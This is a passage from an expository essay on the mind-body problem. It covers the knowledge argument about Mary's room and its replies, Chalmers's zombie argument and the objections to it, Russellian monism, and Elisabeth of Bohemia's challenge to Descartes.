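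1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people's color vision.
2. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she learns a fact about what other people experience when they see red.
3. So there was a fact about other people that she did not know before she left.
4. So not every fact about other people is physical.

Jackson reasoned that if physicalism is true, anyone who knows all the physical facts knows all the facts. This premise replaces Leibniz's premise about God. If complete physical knowledge leaves something out, our world must include some non-physical fact that a purely physical world would lack.

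What Mary learns about other people matters because a physicalist can easily allow that she knew nothing about her own experience of red, which did not exist while she was in the room. But other people were seeing tomatoes all along, and she now realizes that their experiences had a feature she had missed. Jackson also says that she could not have worked this out beforehand by reasoning more carefully.

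The knowledge argument doesn't depend on Mary's room, which may not even keep her from seeing colors, since she might see them in a dream or by rubbing her eyes. The panpsychist Philip Goff instead uses a neuroscientist blind from birth in a February 2026 exchange, which Veit published that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit 2026). Goff claims that she will never know what it is like to see red. He also grants Veit that our beliefs about our own experience can be wrong, and that we don't know from our own case what consciousness is like in every creature. These concessions are useful because critics often attack the knowledge argument by showing that introspection is unreliable. Mary could be wrong about many details of her experience and still have learned something about seeing red.

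### An ability or an acquaintance

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that Mary learns a new fact. Someone who has read every book on cycling still has to practice before they can ride, and when they succeed they gain a skill without necessarily learning anything new about bicycles. Lewis and Nemirow think that knowing what it is like to see red is also a kind of skill. On their account, Mary already knows all the facts before she sees a tomato, and seeing it makes her able to imagine, remember and recognize the experience of red.

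Jackson agrees that Mary gains these abilities but thinks she gains more. Suppose she once heard a lecture in her room on whether we can know what other minds are like. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience when they look at one. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalizing from a single case, but eventually she decides that she does know. Jackson argues that her abilities stayed the same the whole time, so she seems to have been wondering about a fact. He admits he has no proof of this and claims only that his premises are highly plausible.

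A defender of Lewis and Nemirow might say that Mary was wondering whether other people are in the state she can now imagine, but that is a factual question. If she already knew the answer in the room, she must have known it in other terms, as a fact about which brain states people share. The ability reply then seems to need the further idea that Mary has a new way of thinking about an old fact.

The encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument* describes a different account by Earl Conee, who thinks that Mary gains acquaintance with red, which is neither knowledge of a fact nor an ability. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, and for a quality of experience that means having the experience. Similarly, a historian who knows every fact about Venice and then visits it for the first time comes to know the city in a new way, but may learn no new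 facts.

Churchland had made a similar point by distinguishing knowledge by description from knowledge by acquaintance. Jackson replied that the kind of knowledge does not matter. If Mary's acquaintance with red tells her something new about other people, her earlier knowledge was incomplete. The visitor to Venice can check each view against what she has read and should find nothing missing, whereas Mary has nothing in her books to check the look of red against. Conee can insist that the look of red is one of the physical properties she had read about but was not yet acquainted with. Even if that is true, someone would still have to explain why becoming acquainted with the property seems so informative to a person who already knew everything about it.

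### A new concept of an old fact

The most popular answer among a posteriori physicalists is that Mary gains a new concept. In the room, she knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. After leaving, she thinks about the same state using a phenomenal concept, which a person gains by having an experience and attending to it. Her new thought is true because of a fact she already knew.

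Brian Loar developed this idea by starting from our ability to recognize things. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, illustrates it with a cactus. A hiker may recognize a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its botanical name, while a botanist knows the same kind by its biology. The hiker still picks out the cactus through a further property, such as how it looks to her. If Mary picked out a brain state through a further property, a dualist would say that this property is non-physical. The same objection worried Smart about the Morning Star and the Evening Star. Loar answers that a phenomenal concept picks out an experience directly, by means of the experience itself, so no further property is involved.

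Papineau similarly compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. We can talk about a word by putting it between quotation marks. In his view, we think about an experience in much the same way, with a thought of the form "that state: ___", in which the experience itself fills the blank. Mary could not have thought about seeing red this way in her room because she had no experience of red to fill the blank.

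If either account is right, we should expect an explanatory gap even if physicalism is true. The concept of C-fiber firing belongs to a theory that connects it to the concepts of cells, charges and chemicals. A phenomenal concept has no such connections, because a person gets it by having an experience rather than by learning a theory. Reasoning with physical concepts alone will therefore never lead to a conclusion that contains a phenomenal concept. A physicalist can accept that Mary could not have deduced what red is like and still deny that she has discovered a non-physical property.

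Other philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to words such as "now". A person could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is, yet nobody thinks that "now" refers to a non-physical moment. Chalmers replies that this kind of ignorance depends on one's position. Mary may wonder which brain state "this" one is, but another scientist who knows all the physical facts would not wonder this about her. If that scientist has never seen colors, however, he could still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato.

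### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers thinks no account of phenomenal concepts can do everything physicalists want. They want *P*, the complete physical truth about the world, to explain *C*, the claim that people have whatever special psychological features the account attributes to them, such as the power to recognize their experiences directly. They also want *C* to explain *E*, our epistemic situation, which covers which of our beliefs about experience are true and how well justified they are.

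Chalmers's dilemma depends on a particular kind of explanation, one that makes clear why a high-level fact must hold given certain low-level facts. If we can conceive of the low-level facts without the high-level one, we don't have such an explanation.

1. We can conceive of *P* without *E*.
2. If so, we can conceive either of *P* without *C* or of *C* without *E*.
3. If we can conceive of *P* without *C*, then *P* does not explain *C*.
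4. If we can conceive of *C* without *E*, then *C* does not explain *E*.
5. So either *P* does not explain *C* or *C* does not explain *E*.

To support step 1, he imagines a zombie version of Mary leaving her version of the room. The zombie gains some abilities, such as sorting red things together, and she can perhaps think "I am in this state now". But she has no experience of red, so unlike Mary, she gains no substantial knowledge of what it is like. This reasoning requires only that zombies be conceivable, not that they be possible, and most a posteriori physicalists accept that they are conceivable.

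A physicalist might say that phenomenal concepts put us in direct contact with the nature of our experiences, which would explain what Mary learns. But a zombie would have no such contact, so the physical facts do not explain why we have it, and a new explanatory gap replaces the old one. The physicalist might instead say only that people reason about experiences and about brains in separate ways. Neuroscientists could explain that, but it would also be true of zombies, so it does not explain why Mary gains knowledge that her zombie twin lacks.

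The philosopher Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie claims to have "phenomenal consciousness", its words refer to one of its brain states, so the claim is true. To show how this might work, she imagines people called Yogis, who can directly recognize some of their own brain states that have no feel. If Balog is right, Zombie Mary also makes a discovery, and a physical explanation of her situation would explain ours too.

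Chalmers answers that a Yogi who enters a new brain state learns almost nothing, at most that a brain state of that sort is a brain state of that sort. He also thinks Balog has changed the example, since zombies are usually imagined as having no inner life, while hers have a different one that they know as well as we know ours.

A physicalist does better to accept that the physical facts do not transparently explain phenomenal concepts. If pain is a brain state, and a phenomenal concept of pain includes the pain itself, then a purely physical description of the concept will seem to leave something out, for the same reason that a physical description of pain does. Physicalists who hold this view should expect an explanatory gap for phenomenal concepts as well as for consciousness. Chalmers regards this as their most reasonable reply, but he objects that it explains one gap by appealing to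 another, and so gives them no independent reason to think that the gap for consciousness is harmless. He doesn't claim that his dilemma shows a posteriori physicalism to be false.

Physicalists can use an account of phenomenal concepts to show that our situation would look much as it does now if physicalism were true. But dualists can say the same about dualism, so physicalists need some other reason to believe that pain is a brain state. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog describes a stalemate in which each side can defend itself and accuse the other of assuming what it has to prove. She suggests that physicalism and dualism are both true, because they describe one reality in different conceptual schemes. However, they disagree about whether a physical copy of a person could lack experience, and it is hard to see how both could be right. Balog replies that the notion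 of possibility is itself part of each scheme.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up his conclusion in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. His reason concerned what causes our beliefs. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he observes that people know what it is like to see red because seeing red leaves a trace in memory. When Mary sees her first tomato, a purely physical chain of events leads from the tomato to her new belief. Jackson's rough rule is that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since Mary's belief has only physical causes, she has no good reason to think she has learned about anything non-physical.

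In 1982, Jackson thought he could avoid this problem. If two newspapers carry similar reports, one may be good evidence for the other even though neither caused the other. An epiphenomenalist could say that behavior is evidence of experience in the same way, because brain states cause both. Jackson later noticed that we trust the inference from one report to the other only because we have learned how newspapers work. That knowledge depends on newspapers' effects on us, but on his earlier view qualia have no such effects.

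Jackson still had to say what was wrong with the knowledge argument. Many physicalists would have expected him to say that Mary gains only a new concept, but he rejects that answer in *Mind and Illusion*. He compares experience with the temperature of a gas. The average energy of the molecules explains everything the gas does, but we can still say that the gas has a temperature, because we conceive of temperature as whatever does these things. Without this link, Jackson argues, we would have no reason to identify temperature with the energy of the molecules, and might as well conclude that gases have no temperature. He thinks physicalists need a similar link for experience, because if they believe in anything that doesn't follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone, they go beyond what their own evidence supports.

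An a posteriori physicalist can answer that, unlike with temperature, we don't need to deduce pain from physics to be justified in believing in it, because we feel it. This is a reasonable defense of the belief in pain, but it doesn't explain why we should identify pain with nerve activity instead of merely correlating the two. The physicalist has to go back to Smart's appeal to simplicity for that.

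Jackson therefore agrees with his younger self, and with Chalmers, that physicalism would be false if Mary really learned a new fact about other people, but he now denies that she does. His explanation relies on representationalism, the view that the character of an experience consists entirely in how it represents things. A person who tries to describe an experience of a tomato ends up describing the tomato, as something round and red. Jackson concludes that the experience represents something as red but does not itself have the property of redness. Similarly, a belief in fairies represents the world as containing fairies, and a physicalist can accept that people have this belief without believing in fairies.

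He also tries to explain why redness seems non-physical. When we see colors, we detect complicated patterns in the light from objects as easily as we see that a ball is round. Researchers have to gather evidence from many sources to learn something equally complicated, such as that a drug slows a disease. Because we detect the patterns at a glance, we take redness for a simple property of things. No physical property fits this description, so we conclude that redness must be non-physical.

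A belief can also represent a tomato as red, but beliefs don't feel like seeing. Jackson lists five features that distinguish sensory experience. It represents many things at once, and inseparably, since nobody can see a shape without seeing some color or shade. It is immediate, it represents objects as acting on us, and it has a special role in changing what we believe. He thinks any state with all five features must have a feel. When Mary leaves her room, she enters a state of this kind for the first time and becomes able to recognize, remember and imagine it. Jackson ends up agreeing with Lewis and Nemirow, though he says he can't see how anyone could have known they were right without representationalism.

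Torin Alter objects, in a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument*, that a physicalist who accepts representationalism must still face "a representationalist version of the Mary challenge". While in her room, Mary could have read about Jackson's five features, and we can still ask whether she would have known what it is like to represent a tomato in this way. Jackson has to answer that she would, or that there is nothing more to know. A dualist will see no reason to agree that a state with the five features must feel like anything. Jackson's account also fits color better than pain. An experience of a burn may represent damage to the hand, but it is much less natural to say that the hurting is only something the experience represents.

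In *From the Knowledge Argument to Mental Substance* (2016), Howard Robinson challenges the causal reasoning instead. He points out that epiphenomenalism follows from the knowledge argument only if we also assume that physical events never have non-physical causes, which he thinks we need not accept. If the redness of Mary's experience helps to cause her new belief, that belief does not have purely physical causes, so Jackson's rule does not count against it. Jackson's change of mind is therefore only as well supported as his assumption that physical events never have non-physical causes.

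### A conclusion about properties

If the argument works, Mary learns a non-physical fact about a quality of other people's experiences when she leaves the room and sees a tomato. In his original paper, Jackson describes qualia as properties of certain mental states, but Mary does not learn from this fact whether those states belong to a brain, a living body or an immaterial soul.

Churchland objected that if the knowledge argument refutes physicalism, it must refute dualism too. He imagined a dualist lecturing to Mary over her black-and-white television about the laws of "ectoplasm", a ghostly mental stuff. Mary would still learn something when she first saw red. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could in principle teach Mary everything in the physicalist's account of the world but not everything in the dualist's, because a dualist thinks there is more to qualia than a lecture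 can convey. He added that he was defending dualism about attributes, not about a mental stuff like ectoplasm.

His reply protects property dualism, but Churchland's example also shows that positing a soul would do little to close the explanatory gap. If someone told Mary that other people have immaterial minds and described how those minds respond to signals from the eye, she would be no closer to knowing what red looks like. Levine's question about C-fibers also applies to Descartes's view, since it is no clearer why a certain change in an immaterial substance should feel like a burn.

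## The zombie argument and the step from conceivable to possible

Levine's argument was a weaker version of one Kripke (1980) gave in *Naming and Necessity*. Kripke started from a claim about identity that applies to water and heat as much as to pain.

### Kripke on heat and pain

Identity theorists used to say that pain is in fact a brain process but might not have been. They compared this with the fact that the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals. Both descriptions fit Benjamin Franklin, who could have held the post without inventing bifocals.

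Kripke answered that the comparison works only because "the inventor of bifocals" could have described someone else, or nobody, if history had gone differently. A name such as "Benjamin Franklin" picks out the same man in every possible situation. Kripke calls such a name a rigid designator. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they could not have referred to different things, because nothing can exist without itself. "Water" and "H2O" are both rigid, so if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else.

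It still seems that water could have turned out not to be H2O. Kripke explains such impressions away, using heat as his main example. We pick out heat by the sensation it gives us, and something other than moving molecules could have caused that sensation. Creatures who felt it might have called its cause "heat", but they would have been talking about something else. Similarly, a liquid other than water could have filled the lakes and quenched people's thirst.

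An identity theorist needs a similar explanation of why it seems that C-fibers could fire without pain. The obvious one, that they could fire without anyone feeling the firing as pain, fails because pain, unlike heat, can't occur without being felt. It describes C-fibers firing without pain, which is the very situation the identity theorist has to rule out. Nor could something else feel just like pain, since whatever feels like pain is pain.

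Some identity theorists say that a brain state only happens to be a pain, just as Benjamin Franklin happened to be an inventor. It counts as pain because of its causes and effects, which could have been different. Kripke thought this absurd, because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a mental state.

Kripke did not claim to have refuted physicalism. He thought the failure of the usual analogies counted heavily against the usual forms of physicalism, but wrote that it is "no proof that no moves are available". A physicalist could still appeal to phenomenal concepts, for instance, to explain why pain and nerve activity seem separable. Chalmers tried to block this kind of reply by arguing for a general connection between what we can conceive and what is possible.

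### Physical truths without experience

The idea of a zombie is older than Chalmers's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, G. F. Stout used something like it in 1931 to criticize epiphenomenalism. If that view were true, he wrote, human bodies could have gone on building bridges, speaking in Parliament and arguing about materialism in a world where nobody had ever experienced anything. He found this incredible. By the 1970s, other philosophers were using the same idea to argue against physicalism.

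Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets *P* stand for all the microphysical truths about our world and *Q* for some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. Physicalists hold that *P* necessitates *Q*. In symbols, this is □(*P* → *Q*), where the box means "it is metaphysically necessary that". It follows that no possible world makes *P* true and *Q* false. Chalmers's argument in its simplest form is:

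1. "*P* and not *Q*" is conceivable.
2. If "*P* and not *Q*" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "*P* and not *Q*" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Physicalists can allow that a world with all our physical facts could also contain ghosts, so Chalmers sometimes adds to *P* the clause that nothing else exists. His argument resembles Descartes's, except that he imagines a body without experience rather than a mind without a body. Unlike Descartes, he draws a conclusion only about properties, although Ralph Weir uses similar reasoning to argue for non-physical substances.

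Philosophers are divided over the first two premises, but few dispute the third. The 2020 PhilPapers survey included a question about zombies for all participants, and about 1,600 answered it.

| Answer accepted or leaned toward | Share |
|---|---|
| Zombies are inconceivable | 16.4% |
| Zombies are conceivable but not possible | 36.5% |
| Zombies are metaphysically possible | 24.4% |
| Other | 22.5% |

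The most popular answer was therefore to accept the first premise and reject the second, as a posteriori physicalists do.

### Primary and secondary intensions

Chalmers calls something conceivable if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out without observing the world. Someone who has never seen the proof that π is irrational can suppose that it equals some fraction, but a perfect reasoner would find the contradiction, so this is not conceivable in Chalmers's sense. "Water is not H2O" is conceivable, because no amount of reasoning can rule it out, yet if Kripke is right, it could not have been true. The second premise, as it stands, relies on the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, and the water case seems to be a clear counterexample.

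Chalmers answers by distinguishing two ways of thinking about a possible world. Take a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. If we suppose that our own world is like this and chemists have been wrong, we should conclude that water is XYZ. But if we accept that the water around us is H2O and treat the other world as a way things might have been, we should say that its lakes contain no water, only something that looks like it.

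Chalmers therefore gives each word two intensions, which are functions from possible worlds to whatever the word picks out there. The primary intension gives what the word picks out in a world if we suppose that world is our own, and the secondary intension gives what it picks out if we consider that world as an alternative to ours. In the XYZ world, the primary intension of "water" picks out XYZ, but the secondary intension does not.

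A sentence is primarily possible if its primary intension is true in some world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. "Water is not H2O" is primarily but not secondarily possible. So when we conceive of water not being H2O, we are conceiving of a possible world, one with XYZ in its lakes. Chalmers concludes that examples like water are compatible with the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible.

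Physicalism, however, is a claim about secondary possibility. It says that the physical properties our world actually has could not have existed without the experiences that go with them. Chalmers has to get from one kind of possibility to the other, so the argument becomes:

1. "*P* and not *Q*" is ideally conceivable.
2. So "*P* and not *Q*" is primarily possible.
3. If *P* and *Q* each have the same primary and secondary intension, "*P* and not *Q*" is also secondarily possible.
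4. If "*P* and not *Q*" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.

The third step requires the two intensions to coincide. If they don't, the world we have conceived might contain only imitations of our physical properties, or lack only an imitation of pain. Such a world would not refute physicalism, because physicalists make no claims about imitations.

For pain, Chalmers relies on Kripke's observation that whatever feels like pain in a world is pain there, whether we treat that world as our own or as an alternative. The two intensions therefore coincide. Robert Schroer has argued against this claim, but Chalmers thinks the zombie argument would work without it. If "pain" worked like "water", we would recognize pain by some further feature, as we recognize water by its look and taste. We could then conceive of all the physical facts without that feature, so physicalism would be false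 because of that feature rather than pain.

The primary and secondary intensions of a physical term may differ. Physicists understand mass through what it does, such as resisting acceleration. In another possible world, a different property might do all this. The primary intension of "mass" would pick out that property, but on the view that Chalmers finds most plausible, the secondary intension would not.

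| Word | What the primary intension picks out in a world | What the secondary intension picks out in a world |
|---|---|---|
| "Water" | The clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes | H2O |
| "Pain" | Whatever feels like pain | Whatever feels like pain |
| "Mass" | Whatever property plays the role of mass | The property that plays this role in our world |

The zombie world we conceive of may therefore match ours only in structure, with different properties playing the roles of mass and charge. To allow for this, Chalmers concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

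### Are zombies conceivable?

Functionalists reject the first premise because they think the right causes and effects make a state a pain, and a zombie's brain states would have them all. Dennett thinks people who claim to imagine zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough. A zombie at the stove would notice the burn, dread another one and complain about how awful it was. For Dennett, consciousness is a large collection of capacities like these, so anyone who imagines them all has imagined a conscious person.

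Chalmers replies with a version of Block's example, in which tiny people do the work of someone's neurons. He thinks this system would be conscious, but his argument requires only that we can conceive of it not being conscious. If we can, it is hard to see why replacing the people with neurons should make the absence of consciousness inconceivable. Functionalists will deny that we can conceive of this absence even in the system made of tiny people, so the example helps mainly with people who are undecided.

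Other physicalists suspect that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction which a future science will reveal. Chalmers answers that any physics, present or future, describes only how things are structured and how they change. From such descriptions we can deduce only further facts about structure and change. So we could deduce from physics that someone is in pain only if the concept of pain were a concept of structure or function, and anyone who says it is has returned to functionalism.

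Some critics focus on the odd things zombies would say. A zombie that says it loves the smell of coffee could be lying, mistaken, telling the truth or saying nothing meaningful, and Nigel Thomas argues that every option leads to serious trouble. Robert Kirk, who used zombies against physicalism in 1974, later decided that they are inconceivable. According to Sepetyi (2021), Kirk argues that anyone who can conceive of a zombie world can also conceive of it changing into a world whose description is incoherent. Sepetyi replies that Kirk assumes states such as beliefs are physical, which a defender of zombies can deny.

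Chalmers can avoid many of these objections by making his argument without zombies. It requires only a physical duplicate of a person whose experience differs from the original's for a moment, perhaps by a slightly different shade at one point in the background of the visual field. The duplicate would have a rich mental life and would usually be right about it.

*Powerful Qualities, Zombies and Inconceivability* raises an objection that also applies to these duplicates. Philosophers often distinguish an object's dispositions, which concern how it would behave, from its qualities, which concern what it is like in itself. C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that every real property is both a disposition and a quality, and that the two are identical rather than parts of the property. For example, the property that disposes a ball to roll is also one of the ball's qualities. The paper points out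 that a zombie would have all of a person's dispositions but lack some of their qualities. If dispositions and qualities are identical, this is contradictory, and so is the idea of a duplicate who sees a different shade. The view does not imply that everything is conscious, because most qualities are not felt.

The objection depends on a theory of properties that many philosophers reject, though its supporters say they have reasons for it unconnected with the mind. The paper also concedes that reasoning alone may not tell us which disposition is identical with which quality, and this may undo the objection. If reasoning alone can't tell us, a perfect reasoner who knew all of a person's dispositions might be able to deduce that the person had some qualities, but not that one of them was the feeling of pain. On Chalmers's definition, it would then still be conceivable that the physical truths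 hold and the person is not in pain.

### Brute necessities

Chalmers argues that "pain is the firing of C-fibers" would be a much stranger kind of necessary truth than "water is H2O", to which a posteriori physicalists usually compare it. When we conceive of water not being H2O, the XYZ world matches what we have in mind. If physicalism is true and our physical concepts reveal the full nature of what they refer to, no possible world matches our conception of a zombie. Chalmers calls such a truth a "strong necessity". It would be brute, since nothing about our concepts or about other possible worlds would explain why it could not have been false.

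Critics have looked for strong necessities elsewhere. Some theists believe that God exists necessarily, although no reasoning could prove it. Some philosophers hold that the laws of nature could not have been different. Chalmers rejects both views and adds that neither would help physicalists. If God existed necessarily, every physical truth would necessitate God's existence, but nobody would conclude that God is physical. If all laws of nature were necessary, the psychophysical laws that property dualists believe in would be too, and the result would be necessitation dualism. A strong necessity would support physicalism only if it held because experience is nothing over and above the physical.

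The continuum hypothesis in mathematics is a harder case. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and it cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. If it is nonetheless definitely true or definitely false, and no reasoning could show which, then something impossible is conceivable. Chalmers lists this among the most serious challenges to his principle, but he doubts that the hypothesis is definitely true or false. He also doubts that anyone can form a clear positive picture of its being false, as we seem able to do with zombies.

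Many a posteriori physicalists say that strong necessities arise only for experience, and that phenomenal concepts explain why. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin suggest that we think about experiences and about brains with separate mental faculties, so a pain and a brain state would seem separable even if they were one thing. Chalmers objects that explaining why we can conceive of something does not show that we are wrong to infer that it is possible. For example, we also think about color and shape in separate ways, which helps explain how we can conceive of a red square, but red squares are still possible.

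Balog can reply that the cases where Chalmers's principle works are all unlike pain. We associate water with a description, such as "the clear liquid in the lakes", which lets us work out from the physical facts where the water is. On her account, a concept of pain contains the pain itself and involves no such description. So the principle might hold for everything except experience, and its success with water and heat is weak evidence that it holds for zombies. Polcyn (2020), in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?*, makes the related objection that if a physical concept and a phenomenal concept have the same primary intension, zombies are not even primarily possible, however easily we conceive of them.

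These replies do not show that zombies are impossible, and Chalmers can fairly say that physicalists have no uncontroversial example of a strong necessity. But he is the one arguing from conceivability, so he needs conceivability to imply possibility in the one case where his opponents have given a reason to expect an exception. He also suggests that we have a notion of possibility mainly because we need one to make sense of thought and rational inference, and that a notion suited to this purpose could not diverge from ideal conceivability. Physicalists can answer that the notion they use to say what the world contains need not be the same one.

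### Shombies

Another reply turns the zombie argument around. Just as we can apparently conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack experience, we can apparently conceive of beings that are both wholly physical and conscious. Richard Brown calls them "shombies", and Frankish calls them "anti-zombies". The argument runs as follows.

1. It is conceivable that there is everything in *P*, nothing else, and *Q*.
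2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts are enough for *Q*.
4. So zombies are impossible.

The third step depends on the words "nothing else". Two worlds that contain the same physical things and nothing else cannot differ in whether someone is in pain. So if the shombie world is possible, the zombie world is not. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's principle therefore has to say that one of them is not really conceivable, even if both seem to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell, Copeland and Deng argued in 2017 that every conceivability argument has a "mirror argument" of this sort, and that rejecting the mirror argument undermines the original.

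Some conclude from the stalemate that conceivability is no guide to possibility. *The Conceivability of Shombies* grants that it is a guide but still finds the zombie argument inconclusive. Brown thinks philosophers should give the dispute a lower priority, because what seems conceivable now cannot settle it, while later scientific or theoretical work might.

Chalmers replies that shombies may not be conceivable in any strong sense. Many people find it very hard to imagine how pain could be wholly physical, even though it is easy to say that it is. A zombie seems easier to imagine, because we only have to imagine that something is missing. Yet Chalmers admits that the difficulty of imagining physicalism is not obvious enough to serve as a premise against it. He also says that if his principle is a priori, a perfect reasoner could use the zombie argument to rule out shombies. Balog considers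 this special pleading, because a physicalist could start from shombies and use the same principle to rule out zombies.

In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) argues that the two sides are not evenly matched. Defenders of shombies say they accept Chalmers's framework, which includes the claim that "pain" has the same primary and secondary intension. Cortesi thinks this amounts to, or at least implies, what he calls phenomenal essentialism, the view that anyone who thinks of an experience by how it feels is in a position to grasp what it essentially is. But if zombies are inconceivable, a perfect reasoner could deduce every experience from physics, so each experience would have to be some arrangement of physical things. People could then discover the essence of certain physical arrangements just by attending to a headache. Cortesi cites David Lewis's remark that making discoveries in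 neurophysiology can't be so easy.

So defenders of shombies who think zombies are inconceivable must give up phenomenal essentialism. Cortesi argues that this is a serious drawback, because they would have to say that someone could have an excruciating sensation that was not necessarily a real pain. He adds that even if pain had a hidden essence, the way it appears would not, because an appearance is nothing more than how something appears. A physicalist would then have to explain the appearance instead. Cortesi argues only against reductive physicalists who think zombies are inconceivable, and he leaves open whether a posteriori physicalists can accept phenomenal essentialism.

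His argument infers too much from the claim that whatever hurts is pain. That claim implies that hurting is essential to pain, but not that hurting is all there is to pain, or that we know everything about what hurting is. Arnauld's geometer likewise knew one essential feature of his triangle and missed another. A defender of shombies can accept that nothing could feel like pain without being pain, and add that the feeling has a physical nature which introspection does not show us. They would still have to explain how someone could deduce the feeling from that physical nature, as a priori physicalists already had to.

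### Russellian monism

Chalmers's conclusion leaves open one alternative to dualism, Russellian monism, which depends on what we can learn about matter from physics. Bertrand Russell thought that we learn about matter's effects through perception and its relations through physics, but not what it is like in itself. Similarly, someone could learn every rule about how a bishop moves in chess without learning whether the piece is wood or ivory. Russellian monists add that matter's hidden nature is, or gives rise to, experience.

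If they are right, zombies seem possible because we leave out the hidden nature of matter when we imagine them. We imagine a body in which things play the roles of mass and charge, and we find no experience in it. But a body that also shared the hidden nature of our matter would have to be conscious. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar makes this point by distinguishing the properties that physical theory describes from all the properties that physical objects have. A zombie could have all the properties in the first group, but perhaps not all those in the second.

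In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers accepts that the basic gap is between structure and experience rather than between the physical and experience. He leans toward property dualism but is also open to Russellian monism. The hidden properties it posits are simple experiences in one version, which is a form of panpsychism, and protophenomenal in another. Some philosophers, including Stoljar, count Russellian monism as a kind of physicalism because the hidden properties belong to physical things. Balog excludes it because she takes physicalism to mean that nothing mental or proto-mental is fundamental. Chalmers thinks it has much in common with property dualism, whatever we call it.

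Balog also points out that it is controversial whether physics leaves out anything about matter. Even if it does, monists face the combination problem. If every particle in a burned person's brain has some tiny experience, monists must explain how these add up to the person's single experience, in which the burning, the sight of the stove and the sound of their own cry occur together. Physicalists faced the same difficulty in the arguments from the unity of consciousness. Balog thinks it is at least as hard to see how the experiences of particles could produce a human experience as to see how their ordinary physical properties could. Replacing the particles' experiences with protophenomenal properties does not make the problem any easier.

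The combination problem also threatens the argument that led to the view. *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*, a commentary on Chalmers's book, argues that his principle is false if reasoning alone could not establish the connection between hidden properties and experience, because we could then conceive of the hidden properties without the experience even though this is impossible. If reasoning alone could establish the connection, it seems that it should also let us decide between rival hypotheses about the hidden properties of our own bodies, which nobody can do. A monist can answer that we lack the necessary concepts, and that anyone who had them would see why a zombie is impossible. But then the monist can't easily object to physicalists who say that a future science will supply concepts that close the gap. The monist has to rely on Chalmers's claim that further concepts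 of structure could never do this, while hoping that concepts of a different kind could.

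## How an immaterial mind could depend on one particular brain

Substance dualists have to explain how a separate mind is connected to a body, whereas property dualists and Russellian monists avoid this problem by placing experience in the body itself. On Descartes's version of substance dualism, a mind with no size, weight or shape feels what happens to one body out of billions, and an anesthetic injected into that body's arm can apparently stop the mind from thinking.

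### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643, Elisabeth of Bohemia (1618–1680), an exiled princess living in The Hague, wrote to Descartes to ask how the soul, if it is "only a thinking substance", can move the vapor in the nerves and so bring about a voluntary action (*Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, Jonathan Bennett's version, 2017). She argued that a thing's motion seems to depend on how hard it is pushed, on the manner of the push, or on the shape and surface of the thing that pushes it. The first two require contact, and the third requires the pusher to be extended. Descartes held that the soul has no extension, and Elisabeth could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything.

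As Janssen-Lauret notes in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, Elisabeth accepted the same mechanistic physics as Descartes. He could therefore hardly reject her account of how bodies move.

Descartes replied to Elisabeth that we have a few basic notions and go wrong when we try to explain one of them by another. We understand bodies through the notion of extension, the soul through the notion of thought, and the soul's power to move the body through a third notion, that of their union. He thought Elisabeth was picturing the soul's action on the body as one body pushing another. He said that people already believed in a different kind of cause when they thought of a rock's weight as something separate from the rock that carried the rock toward the center of the earth. They had no trouble conceiving how the weight acted, even though they didn't suppose that it pressed a surface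 against the rock. Descartes considered this theory of weight false, but he thought the notion behind it was the right one for understanding how the soul moves the body.

Elisabeth answered that Descartes's example of weight worked against him. If physicists show that weight does not move rocks in this way, our old belief that it did gives us no reason to think that an immaterial thing can push a body. She wrote that she would find it easier to grant that the soul has matter and extension.

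In his second reply, Descartes said that we learn about the union of soul and body from the senses and from ordinary life and conversation, not from philosophy. He said he spent only a few hours a year on thoughts that use the intellect alone. He also admitted that the human mind can't clearly conceive of the union and the distinctness of soul and body at the same time, because it would have to conceive of them as both one thing and two. He told Elisabeth to feel free to attribute matter and extension to the soul, since to do so is to conceive of the union, and to return to their distinctness afterward. She replied that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body but not how. She suggested that the soul might have unknown properties and might be extended after all. No reply from Descartes to this letter is known.

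Descartes was right that we can know one thing affects another before we know how. People knew magnets attract iron long before anyone could explain it. But by his own account, each of us ordinarily experiences being a single person who acts and feels, so this experience is poor evidence that two very different things are interacting.

### Malebranche and Leibniz

Some of Descartes's successors denied that mind and body interact. Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest, argued in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that a true cause must necessarily produce its effect. He could find such a connection only between the will of an all-powerful being and what that being wills. When someone decides to raise an arm, the decision is therefore only the occasion on which God raises it, which is why philosophers call the view occasionalism.

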